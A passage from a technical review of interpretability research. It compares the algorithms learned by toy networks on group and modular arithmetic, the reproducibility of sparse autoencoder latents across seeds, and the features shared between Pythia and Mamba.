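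Later work suggests that the choice is less arbitrary than it looked. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, proved that certain idealised two-layer networks learn irreducible representations one at a time, in a predictable order. If the input encoding favours none of them, the network first learns the real representation with the highest value of

1 / d^((k−1)/2)

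where d is its dimension and k is now the number of elements to combine. For two elements, a four-dimensional representation scores 0.50 and a five-dimensional one 0.45, which is nearly a tie. For five elements the scores are 0.063 and 0.040. This would explain why Chughtai and colleagues, who always combined two elements, saw no strict order. The proof assumes almost-zero initial weights and a polynomial in place of the ReLU, so it applies only loosely to their networks.

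### Two explanations of the same networks

Even networks this small are hard to interpret. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the S₅ experiment and concluded that the networks use a different algorithm, one based on cosets. Cosets are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. For example, all the reorderings that move object 1 to position 5 form one block. A typical neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, and the two cancel exactly when ab belongs to a particular block. Twenty-five such blocks, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any reordering.

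Stander and colleagues found this dependence on cosets in over 99% of the neurons of 228 networks. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which should help a circuit that depends on exact cancellation. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a result that the matrix algorithm doesn't predict.

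The two accounts are partly compatible. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the neurons have both properties, because each is built from a small set of vectors that the representation permutes. The standard representation of S₅ permutes a set of five vectors, while the "standard-sign" representation needs a set of at least ten. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and standard-sign needs 100. This explains why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard representation more often, even though both are four-dimensional.

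Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. Of 100 networks trained on S₅, 45 had a bound of 95% or more, and about half had no useful bound. Many of the networks without a useful bound did depart from the proposed circuit. The coset explanation alone gave no useful bound for any network. The best available explanation therefore covers about half of the seeds, and the rest may differ in ways that nobody has described.

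### The clock and the pizza

For modular addition, the disagreement is about step 2 of the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the version above the clock. It has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. Attention, the part of a Transformer that moves information between positions in the input, can do this. In the pizza algorithm, the network instead averages the two points on the circle:

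½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

For 7 and 9 on the clock face, the average lies at 240°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. For 1 and 3, which also add up to 4, it lies at 60°, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same remainder fall on one line through the centre, so the network has to find which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the average. It needs only absolute values for this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for answer c is approximately

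|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The first factor is a weakness because opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, average to the centre of the circle, which contains no information about their sum. Other frequencies can compensate because they place the same two numbers at different positions on their own circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network trained on addition modulo 59 with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

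The architecture largely determines which algorithm appears. Zhong and colleagues varied an "attention rate" from 0, where every position receives equal attention, to 1, where the network learns the attention pattern. Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low rates and the clock algorithm at high rates, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks switched to the clock at higher rates, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

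However, the comparison leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for future study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a "robust empirical regularity" of modular addition and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence.

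### The case for one abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more general procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders under several smaller moduli. For example, 7 + 9 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4, so the answer modulo 12 must be 4, the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders.

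The networks do something similar with approximate groups of numbers. The nearest neighbours of 4 are 3 and 5 on the circle with frequency 1, and 9 and 11 on the circle with frequency 5. A neuron that responds to one of these neighbourhoods can't distinguish 4 from its neighbours, but 4 is the only number in both {3, 4, 5} and {9, 4, 11}. McCracken and colleagues call such neighbourhoods approximate cosets, because they generalise the exact blocks that Stander and colleagues found.

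The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it learns m random frequencies, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ, when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a 10% margin with a probability of one half, this means four frequencies for n = 59 and eight for n = 5,900. The measured number did grow roughly as the logarithm of n in clock networks, pizza networks and feed-forward networks. The exception was feed-forward networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned every available frequency (29 for n = 59). Adding a layer or a trainable embedding cut this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

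Most of the same team then challenged the distinction between clock and pizza directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, start from the finding that first-layer neurons in all these networks receive an input close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

They then consider all the neurons that share a frequency together. If φ = φ′ in every neuron, these neurons encode only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the pizza. If φ and φ′ are independent, they encode both points separately, which gives a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface). Neurons of this form can't produce the clock's circle, where position depends only on a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues and found that its first layer had the same disc shape as a pizza network's.

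The case for universality is strong for the first layer but weaker for the networks as a whole. Across hundreds of trained models, the inputs that most activate each neuron had almost the same distribution in clock and pizza networks, with a distance of 0.03. The distance to networks that produce a torus was at least 0.17. But the small difference between clock and pizza networks was statistically significant, and on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures the distance was 0.78, which the paper labels very strong. The paper puts the torus in the same family because the disc is a linear projection of it. This criterion is generous, since the torus is just the two input circles side by side.

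*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic structure in diffusion models, a type of generative model, and still describes the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions, which is the older view.

### How the level of description changes the answer

A network trained on addition modulo 59 might use the frequencies 3, 15 and 17. If its input and output symbols are relabelled so that each number t takes the place of 2t modulo 59, the new network still adds correctly, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but its frequencies are now 6, 25 and 29. Over all pairs (a, b), the input to any first-layer neuron in one network has zero correlation with the input to any first-layer neuron in the other. Comparing the two networks' features would therefore show nothing in common, even though one network is a relabelled copy of the other.

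For a prime modulus, such relabelling can turn any frequency into any other. No frequency suits the task better than another, so which ones a network learns depends on the random seed. Two networks that each learn five of the 29 frequencies at random will share fewer than one on average. At least for modular addition, much of the variation that counts against strong universality could come from this arbitrary choice between equivalent frequencies. The representations of S₅ differ in size and in the number of neurons they need, so relabelling can't explain all the variation between networks trained on that group.

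On the other hand, a sufficiently abstract description would make any two networks match if they give the same answers. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is more informative because it predicts wave-like neurons and a logarithmic number of frequencies, and experiments could have contradicted both. It doesn't predict which frequencies a network will use or how the network will combine the inputs a and b, so an explanation of one network's weights still won't transfer directly to another.

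### From toy networks to language models

Some of the mathematics carries over to large language models. Marchetti and colleagues list several studies that found similar periodic features in these models when they do arithmetic. But a language model has to learn many tasks, which may favour a different solution from the one a specialised network finds. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1-8B. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism as it does for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, rather than a separate mechanism for cycles of 12. This shows that one model reuses a mechanism across tasks, but it doesn't show that separately trained models share that mechanism.

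Language also lacks the symmetry that makes all frequencies equally good. Some words and facts are far more common than others, so some features are more useful, and the seed should have less influence on which ones a network learns. Similarly, in modular addition with the modulus 66, which has several factors, McCracken and colleagues found that every architecture preferred frequencies that divide the numbers into exact cosets. The choice of features may therefore vary more between seeds in toy networks with a prime modulus than in language models.

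Limited capacity probably makes shared features harder to match, because it leads neurons to mix features. In narrow networks, McCracken and colleagues found neurons with traces of a second frequency, which faded as they made the networks wider. Such mixing is probably much more common in language models, which have far more features to fit into their neurons than a network that only adds numbers up to 58.

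## Why some autoencoder features do not recur

SAEs trained on the same activations from a single network can learn quite different latents. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared 30% of their features.

When a latent in one SAE has no counterpart in another, the second SAE may have missed a real feature, or the first may have learned noise. The two may also describe the same part of activation space using different directions.

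### Ninety-six autoencoders on one layer

Comparing two SAEs shows whether a latent recurred once, but not how likely it is to recur in general. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights.

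The researchers took one SAE as an anchor. For each of its latents, they searched the other 95 SAEs for a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The reappearance probability of latent i is then

p_i = (number of other SAEs that contain a match for latent i) / 95

The average was about 0.75, which is also the share of latents that one of these SAEs typically has in common with another. This is far above Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but they studied a different model and also required the encoder vectors to match.

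About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%, or four of the 95. If every latent had the same 75% chance of reappearing, nearly all would have reappeared in 60 to 83 of the other SAEs, and almost none in more than 90. Whether a latent recurs therefore depends much more on the latent itself than on chance in a particular run. The exact shares are less certain, because another table in the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size.

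Some features remain unstable even with longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly.

The unstable share also varies between layers and models. With 16,384 latents, it was 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% in layer 10 of GPT-2, and between 0.5% and 4% in three layers of Gemma 2 2B. Increasing the dictionary size had no consistent effect. An increase from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

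The type of SAE matters too. These are some of the results for layer 7 of GPT-2, again with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

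A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any activation below it to zero. With 93 active latents, it reconstructs the activations as well as the TopK SAE with 80, but has only a third as many unstable latents. The L1 SAEs have hardly any unstable latents, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately. Since the network is the same in every row, these differences must come from the SAEs.

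### What the unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of what each latent responds to. Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor" or contain "cran". Stable ones more often respond to how words are used, as with reflexive pronouns or phrases like "so as to". Among explanations that predicted a latent's activity reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

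Unstable latents are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this when testing how much each kind matters, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They set random samples of latents to zero and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the activations. They then inserted the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

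Removing stable latents did far more damage on both measures than removing unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio more than makes up for the difference in frequency, because four unstable latents have a combined frequency of 0.72%. However, stable latents tend to have more very large activations, which probably explains part of their effect.

In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used the pool to build new SAEs. Those that started from the 16,384 vectors with the highest reappearance probabilities explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE after brief further training. Those that started from the least reproducible vectors did worse than an SAE trained for the same amount from random weights.

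Unstable latents can still be useful. During the further training, some latents in the first kind of SAE moved to directions that were less likely to reappear, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction. But the latents that fail to match tend to matter least, so the share of matching latents makes two SAEs look more different than they are.

### Three directions in a plane

Two SAEs can represent exactly the same information but share no latents. Suppose a model represents something as a point in a plane, and an SAE can use two latents at a time to describe it. One SAE might learn decoder vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another learns them at 60°, 180° and 300°.

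Latent activations can't be negative, but each SAE can still describe the whole plane. Every point lies between two neighbouring directions, and adding suitable amounts of those two gives the point exactly. For the point at 30° and distance 1 from the centre, the sums are

- first SAE: 1.15 × (direction at 0°) + 0.58 × (direction at 120°)
- second SAE: 1.15 × (direction at 60°) + 0.58 × (direction at 300°)

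Both SAEs use two latents with the same total activation, so an L1 penalty would be the same for both descriptions. At other points one SAE may have a lower penalty, but if the points are spread evenly around the centre, these differences cancel out. Yet every direction in one SAE is at least 60° from every direction in the other, so the highest cosine similarity is 0.5 and no latents match at a threshold of 0.7.

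Some features do not recur because of basis ambiguity, which means that several sets of directions can describe the same space equally well. The seed then determines which set an SAE learns. In a plane, sparsity would favour an SAE with directions at 0°, 120° and 240° if all the points lay along those directions, but not if the points filled the plane.

A 60° difference is the worst case. If the second set of directions were rotated by a random angle, each direction in the first set would have a match about 76% of the time, because a cosine of 0.7 allows a gap of up to 45.6°. Basis ambiguity within a single plane would therefore rarely produce a latent that reappears in fewer than 5% of SAEs, but it easily could in higher dimensions. If an SAE had forty latents pointing in random directions in a 20-dimensional space, the chance that any of them matched a given direction would be below 1%.

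### Do real autoencoders share subspaces?

If basis ambiguity explains the unstable latents of real SAEs, these latents should occupy the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by finding the r-dimensional subspace that best fits one SAE's unstable decoder vectors, then measuring how much of another SAE's unstable vectors lay within it. The first SAE's subspace fitted these vectors nearly as well as a subspace computed from the vectors themselves.

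They also trained a linear classifier to tell one SAE's unstable decoder vectors from the rest. Its F1 score was roughly 0.7 on both that SAE and others.

The shared region is large, though. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that unstable latents effectively fill 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for an equally large sample of stable latents. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59% of the squared length of a typical random vector, so some overlap between SAEs is inevitable. The better evidence for a shared region is that one SAE's subspace fits another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the other SAE's own subspace does.

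To check that shared subspaces can cause instability, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. Latents for the other twenty reappeared only about 25% of the time and were poor matches for the true features. But the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

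This experiment shows that SAEs can be unstable even when the true features are the same in every run. Different choices of direction within the plane may not explain this instability alone. Twenty latents scattered around a plane would almost always include one within 45.6° of any given direction, so the reappearance probability should have been close to 1. The SAEs may have used only a few latents for the plane, or latents that mixed it with other features.

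Basis ambiguity remains a plausible explanation for real models, but nobody has shown that it is the main one. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way. A recurring subspace could contain many distinct features that SAEs fail to separate, as in the artificial data. It could also contain a continuous quantity with no single correct set of directions.

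The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Few latents were stable over a wide range of similarity thresholds. The stable latents of the trained GPT-2 must therefore depend on something the model learned, not just on the SAE's training method. The automatic explanations of the untrained model's latents could still score highly, so a high-scoring explanation is poor evidence that a latent will recur.

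### When there is only one possible dictionary

Under some conditions, two SAEs will provably learn the same dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) apply an older theorem to TopK SAEs in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. The theorem mainly requires the spark condition, which means that no two different weighted sums of at most k dictionary vectors are equal.

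Suppose two dictionaries both satisfy this condition and both reproduce the same, sufficiently varied data exactly, using at most k vectors for each data point. Under the theorem, they must be identical apart from the order, length and sign of their vectors.

The three directions in a plane fail the condition for k = 2 because they add up to zero, so the sum of the first two is the negative of the third. The twenty features that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in one plane fail it for the same reason.

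Real activations probably violate several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes exact reconstruction, but the main TopK SAE in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment left about 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem also assumes that every input combines at most k features, with the same k for all inputs, though a short, simple text may well need fewer features than a complicated one.

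The theorem also needs a vast amount of data. For a dictionary of n vectors, the number of examples that guarantees a unique answer is

k × (number of ways to choose k vectors from n)²

With n = 16,384 and k = 64, the number of examples the formula gives has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. In Song and colleagues' first synthetic test, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but the SAEs learned the right dictionary from 50,000.

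The spark condition may also fail. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs often learn both a vector and its near opposite, because latent activations can't be negative. An exact pair of opposites violates the condition even for k = 1.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs with identical decoder vectors can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input. The SAEs could therefore identify different features in the same sentence, and the reappearance probabilities above wouldn't reflect the difference.

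### Dictionaries of the wrong size

Song and colleagues tested how SAEs behave when the theorem's conditions hold only partly. They generated data from known features and scored each SAE by pairing its decoder vectors one to one with the true features and averaging the absolute cosine similarity across the pairs. They compared SAEs from different seeds in the same way.

This score ignores signs, so it can overstate how well two dictionaries match. The two dictionaries in the plane would score a perfect 1, since each direction in one is opposite a direction in the other. But with non-negative activations, a latent can't replace one that points in the opposite direction.

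The simplest test used data with 16 true features in eight dimensions and an SAE with 16 latents. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features, and L1 SAEs scored 0.63. Two unrelated dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the L1 SAEs recovered very little.

Two SAEs can disagree even when both have found all the true features, if they have more latents than there are features. With 160 latents for 80 true features, TopK SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other. Several latents can approximate the same feature, and each run learns a different set of approximations.

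SAEs with too few latents can learn different features in different runs. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the scores fell to 0.75 against the true features and 0.60 between runs. A nearly identical test in 20 dimensions gave 0.74 and 0.62. Unrelated directions in 20 dimensions would score about 0.65 and 0.5, so these SAEs did only a little better than chance.

Language models probably have far more features than any SAE has latents, and some features are much more common than others. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided 800 features into ten groups, with the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. An SAE with 80 latents devoted a disproportionate number of them to the common groups:

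latents for a group ∝ (frequency of the group)^1.34

A group that was twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many latents, and SAEs recovered common groups better than rare ones. In a larger simulation with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, latents that activated more often had closer counterparts in other runs.

Real SAEs follow the same trend. Song and colleagues paired the latents of two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often they were active:

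| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Rarity is probably not the whole explanation. The unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' study were active about 1,800 times per million tokens on average, and Song and colleagues found that feature pairs active that often were usually very similar. But many of the unstable latents may be much rarer than the average, and the two studies used different models.

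The studies also differ on which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues compared seven types on Pythia-160M and found that TopK and a close variant scored highest, at about 0.80. In Gerasimov and colleagues' table, L1 SAEs are by far the most stable. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many latents that were hardly ever active, which lowered their average, so the difference may come from how each team trained its L1 SAEs. Until someone compares the two types under the same conditions, it is unclear which is more reproducible.

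### Features that split and combine

The number of latents also affects what each latent represents. One latent can become several in a larger SAE, which is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger SAE it became three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicated it.

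Latents whose best cosine similarity with the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while latents above 0.7 tended to make it worse. Gerasimov and colleagues took their threshold from this work. The threshold isn't universal, since Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. A larger SAE therefore finds new features as well as splitting up those found by a smaller one.

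Larger SAEs also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can instead have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. This is sparser, so training favours it, even though the network has no separate feature for blue squares.

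Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real SAE with 49,152 latents by training a second SAE on its decoder vectors. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so many latents may not be simple combinations.

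Leask and colleagues varied the size of the SAE, not its seed. Two SAEs of the same size trained from different seeds might plausibly also split and combine features differently, with one learning "blue" and "square" and the other "blue square". A matching threshold of 0.7 cosine similarity would partly hide this difference. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and the combined latent weights them equally, its similarity with each is 0.71, just enough for a match. An equal combination of three perpendicular features would have a similarity of 0.58 with each, too low to match any of them.

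### Concepts that are curved

Some concepts may not correspond to separate directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B represents continuous quantities. Times through the week lie roughly on a circle in its activation space, and years on a helix. Curved shapes like these are examples of manifolds. When the researchers moved an activation gradually along the circle from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

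An SAE could represent a circle with a small fixed group of latents that together span its plane, or it could tile the circle, with each latent active on only one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Describing a shape well took many more latents than the shape has dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

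A smooth curve has no natural boundaries to separate one SAE latent from the next. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain why SAEs from different seeds have different latents, but they compared SAEs of different types and sizes, not different seeds. The decoder vectors agreed only weakly, while the activations agreed strongly on inputs from a single concept. This is good evidence that SAEs can preserve the same shape with different latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests that broad groups of related features may be more consistent across seeds than individual ones.

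A simple circle probably can't explain the unstable latents, however. If two SAEs each divided a circle evenly among eight latents, every latent would be within 22.5° of one in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, so all of them would count as matches. Curved concepts could produce unstable latents only if they took up more dimensions or the latents mixed them with other concepts. Bhalla and colleagues did find such mixed latents.

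Curved concepts might also cause instability indirectly, by using up latents that could otherwise represent rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that dividing the circle among more latents kept reducing the training loss slightly. An SAE might therefore reduce its loss more by adding latents to a common curved concept than by learning a rare feature. In one of their simulations, a single curved concept took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

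Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, adding latents soon stopped helping. If real SAEs are like that, curved concepts would leave plenty of latents for rare features.

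## Features in a Transformer and in Mamba

Unmatched SAE latents don't necessarily mean that two networks differ. Comparisons between networks are much easier to interpret if researchers also train the SAE twice on a single network and measure how much the latents differ between runs.

### Two seeds of a one-layer Transformer

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer Transformers that differed only in their random seed, then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each. Over 41 million tokens, the median correlation between a latent in the first SAE and its most correlated latent in the second was 0.72. For the networks' neurons, the median was 0.46.

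Some of the shared features would have been very hard to find by comparing neurons. A latent for base64 text had a correlation of 0.85 with its counterpart in the other network, but at most 0.18 with any neuron in its own network. Latents for Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with their counterparts. Bricken and colleagues chose these four latents because they were easy to check, so they aren't typical.

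Two latents can be active on the same text without having the same effect on the network's output. The two Arabic latents' effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a correlation of 0.23. In the most extreme case, two latents both responded to "pone", a journal abbreviation used in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on token scores were negatively correlated. Both strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next, and their other effects were small and mostly on implausible tokens. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, latents with similar activations usually had similar effects.

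They also trained an SAE on a network whose weights they had randomly shuffled. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", while most of the others made little sense. A shuffled network has lost whatever it learned, so these single-token latents must come from the text it receives. A single-token latent shared by two trained networks is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing.

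### How Mamba passes information along a text

In a Transformer, attention lets each position in a text read directly from any earlier position, at a cost that grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, is a state-space model. It processes the text in order and carries information forward in a state of fixed size, so its cost grows only in proportion to the length. In each layer, a short convolution first mixes the current token with the three before it to give a vector c_i. The layer then updates its state h:

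h_i = F_a(c_i) · h_{i−1} + F_b(c_i)

F_a determines how much of the old state remains, and F_b determines what the layer adds. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains that in the later Mamba-2, F_a is a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. In Mamba, information from early in a text can influence a later prediction only if it remains in the state through all the updates in between, whereas a Transformer can attend directly to the original position.

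Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers, so it has no obvious counterpart to a Transformer's neurons. Researchers can still train SAEs on both architectures in the same way, because both have a residual stream.

### Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared the Transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. The two models were trained on the same dataset and use the same tokenizer. Both have a 768-dimensional residual stream, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24.

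The researchers trained an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every layer of both models. They then ran the models on 1 million tokens from SlimPajama, a large text collection. For each of Pythia's 294,912 latents, they recorded the highest correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba.

These correlations averaged 0.68. More than 55% of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. For random SAEs with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, the average was less than 0.2. Wang and colleagues also compared Pythia's neurons with their nearest equivalents in Mamba and found an average correlation of only 0.29.

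However, a million tokens isn't much text for rare latents. A latent that is active on only two tokens has a correlation of about 0.71 with any latent that is active on one of those tokens and no others. With nearly 590,000 Mamba latents to choose from, some high correlations could arise this way by chance.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the search with two smaller changes. In one, they replaced Mamba with a Pythia model trained from another seed. In the other, they kept the same Pythia model and only trained new SAEs from another seed. These are the average correlations in the main experiment and in some of its variations:

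| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText instead of SlimPajama | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Twice as many latents | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The OpenWebText averages were the main result in the first version of the paper, where Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found that over 30% of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.95. The later version adds a random baseline. TopK SAEs agreed less than L1 SAEs even on a single model, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, where L1 SAEs were the most stable across seeds.

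### Where the similarity is lost

On OpenWebText, the average correlation between Pythia and Mamba is 0.26 below 1. Retraining the SAEs on the same Pythia model produces a shortfall of 0.19. Changing the model's seed adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds 0.02. In the main experiment, the shortfall is 0.32, and the same three changes contribute 0.19, 0.08 and 0.04 after rounding. Retraining the SAEs accounts for 59% to 77% of the shortfall in every row of the table.

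Most of the apparent difference between a Transformer and Mamba therefore arises even when the model stays the same. Changing the architecture adds only a small loss, usually smaller than the loss from a new seed. In the models with 2.8 billion parameters, however, changing the architecture adds 0.055, while replacing one Pythia model with another adds 0.031.

These differences are not strictly additive, though. If each change disturbed the latents independently, the correlations would multiply. In the main experiment, new SAEs would then preserve 0.81 of the correlation, a new model seed 0.90 of what remained, and a new architecture 0.94 of that. The three changes would still rank in the same order of importance, but the sizes of their effects would be different.

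Unreliable SAEs can also hide differences between models. If a latent is mostly noise and has a best correlation of 0.2 in all three comparisons, the subtraction attributes its whole shortfall of 0.8 to the SAE and none to the models. A better SAE might have found a real feature in its place, one that exists in Pythia but not in Mamba. The 0.02 and 0.04 are therefore not upper limits on how much the architecture matters.

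The direction of the search also matters. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's latents gives an average of 0.74, slightly higher than the average between two Pythia seeds. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple latents, which are easier to match. They had no second seed of Mamba, so it isn't clear how well Mamba's latents would match those of another Mamba model.

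To isolate the effect of the architecture, Wang and colleagues took each Pythia latent's best correlation in Mamba and subtracted its best correlation in the other Pythia model. The difference was between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90% of the latents, and within 0.05 of zero for more than 60%. This suggests that the architecture made little measurable difference for those 60%. Wang and colleagues conclude that these latents are consistently present in both architectures, but a latent with a correlation of 0.15 in both comparisons would also have a difference of zero, even though neither model has a good match for it.

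### Simple and complex features

Most latents with correlations close to 1 are simple and respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. More complex latents usually have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. For example, a Pythia latent for the phrase "more or less" has a match in Mamba with a correlation of 0.83, but the best match for a latent for certain kinds of written works, such as hymns and treatises, reaches only 0.36.

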